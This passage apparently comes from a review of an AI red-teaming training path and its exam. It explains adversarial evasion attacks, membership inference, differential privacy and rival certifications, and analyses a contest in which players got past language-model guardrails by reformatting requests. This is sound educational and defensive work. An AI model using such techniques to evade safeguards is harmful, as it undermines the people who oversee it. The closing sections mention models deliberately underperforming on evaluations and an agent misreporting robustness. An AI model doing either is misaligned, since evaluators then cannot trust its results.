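The attack works because tiny changes add up when they all push the same way. Suppose an image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the model gives the correct answer with log-odds of +3.0, or 95%. Suppose also that changing one pixel by 0.01 lowers the log-odds by 0.005, which is too little to notice. Changing all 784 pixels by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the log-odds, lowers them by about 3.9, and the model's confidence in the correct answer falls to 29%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the log-odds by only about 0.14. These numbers are also illustrative, and they assume that the model responds almost linearly over this small range. PandaSt0rm describes a handwritten 7 that a model confidently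 classifies as a 2 after changes of less than 1%.

The other methods differ mainly in how they measure the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed.

| Method | What it limits or minimises | How it works |
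|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Limits the change to each pixel (L∞) | One step of size ε |
| Iterative FGSM | Limits the change to each pixel (L∞) | Several smaller steps, with a new gradient each time and a correction if a pixel passes the limit |
| DeepFool | Minimises the overall distance, usually L2 | Treats the nearest class boundary as flat, steps to it, and repeats |
| ElasticNet | Minimises a mix of L1 and squared L2 along with the attack's own loss | Shrinks unimportant changes to exactly zero |
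| Jacobian saliency attack | Limits the number of changed pixels (L0) | Changes the one or two most useful pixels at a time |

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues proposed iterative FGSM in 2016. That same year, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published DeepFool, and Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published the Jacobian saliency attack. Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues published ElasticNet in 2018.

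ElasticNet looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The function f is low when the attack succeeds, c sets how much success matters compared with a small change, and β controls how strongly the method favours changing few pixels. The L1 term does this because it still charges noticeably for tiny changes, whereas squaring makes them almost free. Changes that contribute little to the attack therefore disappear.

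The Jacobian saliency attack is named after the Jacobian, a table of how each model output changes with each input. The attacker uses this table to find the pixels whose changes would most raise the score of the class they want and lower the scores of the others.

As PandaSt0rm notes, attacks that change few inputs are useful when the attacker can only flip a few bits in a program or replace a few words in a text. They can also escape detectors that look for noise across a whole image. A model that resists FGSM may still fail when a few pixels change a lot, so a tester should try both kinds of attack.

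### Transferability and adversarial training

Keeping a model secret is only a partial defence, because an attacker can train a substitute, build a hostile input that fools it, and send that input to the real target. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that inputs built to fool one model often fool others, a property called transferability. The attack works best when the two models have similar designs or training data. An attacker who has already copied the target by querying it has a good substitute.

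In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. They generate hostile inputs against its current weights, label them correctly, train on them and repeat as the model changes. The model learns to give the same answer for inputs very close to each example. Generating the hostile inputs takes extra computing power, and strong iterative attacks take even more.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal inputs, because the model has to stop relying on fine details that help with those inputs but are easy to manipulate. Aleksander Madry and colleagues measured this in 2017 on a standard set of small photographs. Adversarial training raised their larger network's accuracy under a strong iterative attack from under 5% to about 46%, but lowered its accuracy on normal photographs from about 95% to 87%. That may be a good trade for a malware detector, which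 faces attackers every day, but probably not for a program that sorts holiday photos. The protection can also fail if an attacker's changes are larger than those used in training, or of a different kind.

The first-order module also covers input filtering. Hack The Box's *Discover gradient-based adversarial attacks in new Academy Module* says learners assess the gap between a model's accuracy and its robustness. The most useful finding for a client is often how large a change to the input an attacker needs to succeed at a given rate. According to PandaSt0rm, SAIF recommends that red teams keep measuring this on models in use.

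### Membership inference

AI Privacy covers attackers who want to learn about the people in the training data. In a membership inference attack, they already have someone's record and want to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone whose record was in the data has had cancer.

The attack works because models tend to fit their training examples too closely, which is called overfitting. In *AI Privacy*, PandaSt0rm gives the example of a model that is 95% confident about a record it trained on and 80% confident about a similar one it has never seen. One such answer proves little, since some new records are simply easy. Reza Shokri and colleagues therefore developed a method in 2017 for learning what the difference usually looks like:

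1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target.
2. They query the shadow models with records that were in the training data and records that were not. They know which is which, because they did the training.
3. They train a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart from the models' answers.
4. They query the real target with the person's record and give its answer to this classifier.

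Standard ways of reducing overfitting, such as stopping training early, make the attack harder but don't rule it out. A model's owner can also watch for suspicious queries and return less detailed answers. When testers report a success rate, 50% is the right baseline only if half of the tested records were in the training data. If only one in a thousand was, an attack that does only modestly better than guessing will mostly produce false alarms.

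### Differential privacy

NIST warns that most defences against attacks on machine learning are supported by experience rather than proof, so a new attack may defeat them. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is an exception because it provably limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of training.

Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

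Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This ε limits how much privacy a person may lose, and smaller values give more protection. It is unrelated to the ε in FGSM. δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, often around one in 100,000. If both were zero, every dataset would lead to the same range of results, and the model couldn't learn anything.

The definition limits membership inference. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that someone was in the data can become at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure, which is about 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has therefore promised very little.

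The module teaches two ways to achieve it. One is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It is a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Ordinary training averages the gradients from a small batch of examples and uses the result to update the model's weights. DP-SGD first clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length, so that no single record can change the weights much. It then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum, which hides the remaining influence. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee slightly, and the developer keeps track of the total loss.

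PATE, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, protects sensitive records by keeping the models trained on them private. The developer splits the data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public data, the developer adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. The developer deploys only the student. Each record is used to train only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote. If 90 of 100 teachers agree, neither that vote nor moderate noise will change the result. If they split 51 to 49, the noise may change the result, and the student may learn a wrong label.

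Both methods make the model less useful. With DP-SGD on a standard set of handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5, compared with 98.3% without privacy. At ε = 8, where accuracy fell least, the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks usually succeed far less than it allows. Accuracy tends to fall most on rare cases, because clipping and noise can erase a pattern that appears in only a few records. PATE also needs enough sensitive data to train many teachers, plus suitable public data for the student, which a hospital with a few hundred patients is unlikely to have.

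## Does the path prepare people for work in AI security?

People who complete the path earn a badge, which proves that they finished the exercises, perhaps with a lot of help. Hack The Box offers the COAE exam as stronger proof. It announced the exam in December 2025 for the first quarter of 2026 and launched it on 2 April 2026.

### The exam

In the exam, candidates have seven days to attack the AI systems of a simulated company and write a report. According to Hack The Box, the exam covers adversarial machine learning, data poisoning, attacks on language models, application and system security, privacy and defence. Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)* gives a shorter list that omits poisoning and privacy, so it would be safer to prepare for the longer one.

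The report has to meet a commercial standard. Hack The Box's *AI Security Assessment* (2026), a public template, calls for each finding's root cause, effect on security, severity score, walkthrough, and short-, medium- and long-term fixes. It excludes theoretical attacks and unverified scanner results. Belt, who passed the exam, has seen strong technical people lose marks on similar exams because of their writing. He also warns that seven days is short, since HTB allows ten for several of its other advanced exams.

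HTB's general exam rules are older than the COAE but probably apply to it. According to Diablo's *Academy Certifications*, candidates must first complete the whole path, then earn a minimum number of points and submit the report. Those who fail get a second attempt only if they submitted a report the first time. Marking takes up to 20 business days.

Silver Annual is the cheapest plan that HTB advertises for the exam. HTB raised its price from $490 to $550 a year on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Pricing changes on HTB Academy*. The plan includes vouchers for one junior exam and one "specialist" exam. The COAE apparently counts as the specialist exam, despite having "Expert" in its name. Anyone who wants only the lessons can pay $30 a month, which is cheaper than buying the modules individually for people who finish within about six months.

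Neither of HTB's announcements gives a pass mark or a pass rate. An employer therefore can't tell from them how selective the exam is.

### Rival certifications

Other training companies released AI security exams at about the same time. OffSec, known for its penetration testing exams, launched the OSAI at the end of March 2026. CompTIA launched SecAI+ in February, and EC-Council has been inviting applications for a trial version of its COASP exam.

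| Exam | Format | Length | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAE (HTB) | Practical assessment and report | 7 days | Language models, applications, poisoning, evasion, privacy, defence |
| OSAI (OffSec) | Supervised practical assessment and report | 24 hours, plus 24 for the report | Language models, agents, AI infrastructure, ordinary network attacks |
| COASP (EC-Council) | 65 multiple-choice and 5 practical questions | 6 hours | Attacks on models, agents and supply chains, plus governance and defence |
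| SecAI+ (CompTIA) | Up to 60 multiple-choice and practical questions | 1 hour | Securing AI, using AI in security work, governance |

The OSAI is the COAE's closest rival. OffSec (2026) describes a course on attacking generative AI applications, agents, machine learning pipelines and the infrastructure under them. In the exam, candidates enter a company's network from outside and move through it. The points OffSec publishes for each kind of machine imply that five of the eight scored machines have an AI weakness. Those five are worth 75 of the 100 points, enough to pass, though candidates may have to break into ordinary machines to reach them.

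An OffSec employee supervises the OSAI exam remotely, whereas Belt says that nobody supervises the COAE. Employers therefore have less assurance that a COAE holder worked alone. But the COAE's week of testing followed by a long report is closer to a consultant's normal job than the OSAI's 24-hour exam. The OSAI is also much more expensive, and OffSec's *AI-300* lists prices starting at $1,749.

EC-Council's *EXAM Blueprint v1 Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* shows that 65 of the exam's 70 questions are multiple choice, so EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* is generous in calling it "hands-on". It also wrongly calls the COASP the only credential of its kind, since the COAE and OSAI test the same kind of work. The COASP does give 16% of its weight to governance and defensive engineering, which may suit someone who advises managers.

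CompTIA's *SecAI+* is mainly for defenders, with 40% of the marks for securing AI systems and 24% for using AI in tasks such as detecting threats. Belt adds that SANS, another large training company, is releasing AI courses through 2026, but some of its "offensive AI" courses teach people to attack with AI rather than to attack AI systems.

The COAE suits someone who wants to learn the mathematics of evasion and privacy, while the OSAI better suits a tester who already attacks company networks and now finds AI agents in them.

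### What three learners thought

Three learners who reviewed the path in detail liked the modules on language models and applications but found the mathematics hard. *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review* gives five stars to the modules on prompt injection, model outputs, and applications and systems. It gives three stars to gradient attacks, two to sparsity attacks and one to privacy, where repeatedly retraining models made the final assessment slow. The reviewer, who has a security background, attributes the three-star score to personal experience rather than the quality of the material. The review calls the path the best value of any AI red teaming course the reviewer had found.

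*Hack The Box Academy* describes the same difficulty, but its author enjoyed the material once past it. The author needed ChatGPT to decode the notation, yet called the understanding gained from the sparsity module "transformative". The path took the author about two months alongside other commitments, compared with HTB's estimate of 19 days of study.

Belt could not always learn the mathematics from HTB's lessons alone. When he got stuck, he read an outside explanation, then rewrote the attack from scratch. He advises people with a background like his to work through the early modules properly. The first reviewer says future red teamers can safely skip the heavy mathematics in the first module, but gives low scores to the later modules that depend on it. Belt's advice is probably better, at least for anyone planning to take the exam.

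The first reviewer also used a chatbot to help write code for a skills assessment, and thanks a colleague and HTB's Discord community for their help. That is a reasonable way to learn, but an employer should ask a badge holder to explain an attack before assuming they could carry one out alone.

All three reviewers finished the path and cared enough to write about it. People who gave up halfway might describe it quite differently. None of the reviewers describes getting a job through it.

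### How many people finish

HTB's badge pages show how many people had completed each part of the path by around December 2025. The table combines the pages for two modules by Hack The Box (*Fundamentals of AI* and *Applications of AI in InfoSec*), two modules by vautia, and the path itself.

| Module or path | Completions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentals of AI (first module) | 5,035 |
| Applications of AI in InfoSec (second) | 1,248 |
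| Introduction to Red Teaming AI (third) | 1,615 |
| Attacking AI – Application and System (seventh) | 292 |
| Whole path | 445 |

More people seem to have completed the path than one of its required modules because HTB awarded the early badges when the path was much shorter. Hack The Box's *HTB Academy Student Transcript* shows that one learner had completed 100% of the path in mid-2025, when it had three modules. At most 292 people had finished all twelve modules by the time of these counts, and the real number was probably lower.

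The completion counts don't show that about 94% of learners gave up. The seventh module had been available for only a few months, and the complete path for even less time. HTB refunds the first module's full price in credits, so many people may have tried it with no plan to continue. At least one person completed the first module in December 2024, before the path existed. The third module has more completions than the second, so some learners were picking modules instead of following the order.

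The numbers are still small for HTB. *Shells & Payloads*, an ordinary penetration testing module, had 18,042 completions in the same period. When HTB launched the COAE, it wrote that "thousands" had been studying the path's material. That is plausible as a count of people who had started, but not of people who had finished by December. All of these counts predate the exam, which may have attracted more learners since.

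### The "skills gap" argument

Hack The Box's main evidence that the industry needs this training is a ten-day capture-the-flag (CTF) event it ran with HackerOne in September 2025. Players had to break into prepared AI systems to find hidden strings. In its December press release, Hack The Box said that only 43% of registrants had completed at least one challenge, and called this "a clear signal of a significant skills gap".

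The percentage is correct. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 217 of 504 registrants solved at least one of the eleven challenges. The other 287 include people who tried and failed and people who signed up and never came back, and the paper doesn't separate them. Bozdemir and colleagues call this drop-off common in such contests.

The logs suggest that at least 39 of the 287 people who solved nothing never opened a challenge, and the true number is probably much higher. For those people, the lack of a solution isn't evidence about their skills. Players started challenges 2,116 times and submitted 1,772 correct answers, so if every solution required a start, 344 starts led to no solution. At least 96 of those were by teams that had solved something else but failed the final challenge, which leaves at most 248 for the 287 people who solved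 nothing.

Two other figures from the paper need similar care:

- **98% solved the first task.** This is 213 of the 217 "active" players, but the paper counts players as active only if they solved something. Since the first task was also the easiest, the figure could hardly have been low.
- **34% solved the last task.** This is 74 of the same 217, but 47 of them never opened it. Among the 170 who did, 44% succeeded.

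The last task required several steps to get around an application's access controls, and it is the best evidence in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* (b3rt0ll0 and z4nn, 2025) that players' skills have a limit. Even so, the median active player solved 10 of the 11 challenges, and half of the players got their first solution within about 20 minutes of starting. The paper describes a split between a third who solved everything and "many" who solved very little. Its counts show a less extreme split, with 72 players solving all eleven challenges, 52 solving ten, and the other 93 averaging about five.

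The paper also says that manipulating a model's output was easier than extracting secrets from it, with average success rates of 82.5% and 74.6%. But these averages cover only two manipulation challenges and nine extraction challenges, including the final one. Without the final challenge, the extraction average rises to about 80%, which removes most of the difference.

Even if the skills gap is real, that doesn't show that the path closes it. The paper doesn't report which players had taken any of the modules, so readers can't compare them with the rest. HTB's press release presents the path as a response to the gap, but the path launched eight months before the contest. HTB could test its claim fairly easily by comparing path graduates with other experienced testers at its next contest.

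### Jobs the path fits

The public evidence on hiring is mostly about cybersecurity as a whole. When HTB announced a partnership with LinkedIn, it cited LinkedIn data showing that the number of companies hiring for cybersecurity skills rose 75% in a year and job postings rose 31%. Those figures don't separate AI work from other work. The COAE announcement says that AI expertise is becoming a requirement for senior red teaming roles, but gives no job data. Several companies launched exams within weeks of each other, which shows that they expect demand but not that employers ask for the certificates.

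The path's content is probably closest to the Vulnerability Analysis role in the NICE framework, the US government's list of cybersecurity roles and the skills they need. Securium Academy's *COASP vs OSAI+ (AI-300)*, a training reseller's guide, matches the COASP to that role and to a Defense Department role for specialists who test AI. EC-Council's blueprint also maps topics to the department's own list of roles. HTB's announcements of the COAE mention neither list. The COASP may therefore be easier to match to a US defence vacancy, even though it is weaker evidence of practical skill.

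The path best suits penetration testers and application security engineers, especially if their clients are adding chatbots to existing products. They already know web security, and the path teaches them what changes when a model writes the database query. It also suits machine learning engineers who maintain spam filters, fraud detectors or malware classifiers, since few security courses have 63 sections on evasion. These engineers will find the mathematics easier than the reviewers did, but may need to learn web security first.

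People who test AI agents will need further training on agents. Governance staff need much less mathematics and more law and policy than the path teaches. Analysts who watch for attacks in progress will find useful background but little practice in detection.

Evaluating frontier models for dangerous behaviour is a different job from attacking them. An attacker needs to succeed only once, but an evaluator may have to show that a model can't do something, such as help a novice make a weapon. If the model fails the test, the evaluator has to work out whether it lacks the ability, was badly prompted or deliberately underperformed. That takes experimental design, statistics and usually an expert in the subject being tested. The path's lessons on jailbreaking and machine learning are a useful start, but they don't cover these skills.

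### Will AI take over the testing?

AI can already do part of the work that the path trains people for. In April 2025, HTB ran a contest between autonomous AI teams and 403 human teams on ordinary hacking challenges. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the humans, but the humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted HTB's chief product officer, Gerasimos Marketos, who said "human oversight remains vital" where the stakes are high. HTB made the same case when it launched the COAE, inviting people to "be the human element in AI hacking".

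The contest is now weak evidence for that position. Models have improved greatly since April 2025, so the lead humans had then on multi-step problems may have shrunk or disappeared. HTB also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells training to people, though it also sells a testing ground for AI agents.

OffSec has gone further in adapting its exam. It expects OSAI candidates to use AI at every stage, from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely hard. OffSec now considers directing an AI part of a red teamer's job, but none of the twelve modules in HTB's path is devoted to it.

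Hack The Box wrote in 2026 that "static learning paths" and one-off tests are no longer enough, partly because of AI agents. The path has kept the same twelve modules since 2025, and the COAE is a one-off test, so the criticism applies to both.

The most repetitive parts of the work will probably be automated first. In the HackerOne contest, players reliably got past filters by putting their requests into a different format, and a program can try hundreds of formats in the time a person takes to try one. Well-known attacks such as FGSM are also easy to automate, and chatbots have already helped one reviewer write the code. Agreeing with a client on what to attack and judging which findings would really hurt the business will probably take longer to automate.

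Someone also has to check the AI's findings, because an agent may report that a classifier is robust after trying only an attack that was bound to fail. A tester who has worked through the gradients by hand, as Belt did, is more likely to notice the mistake.
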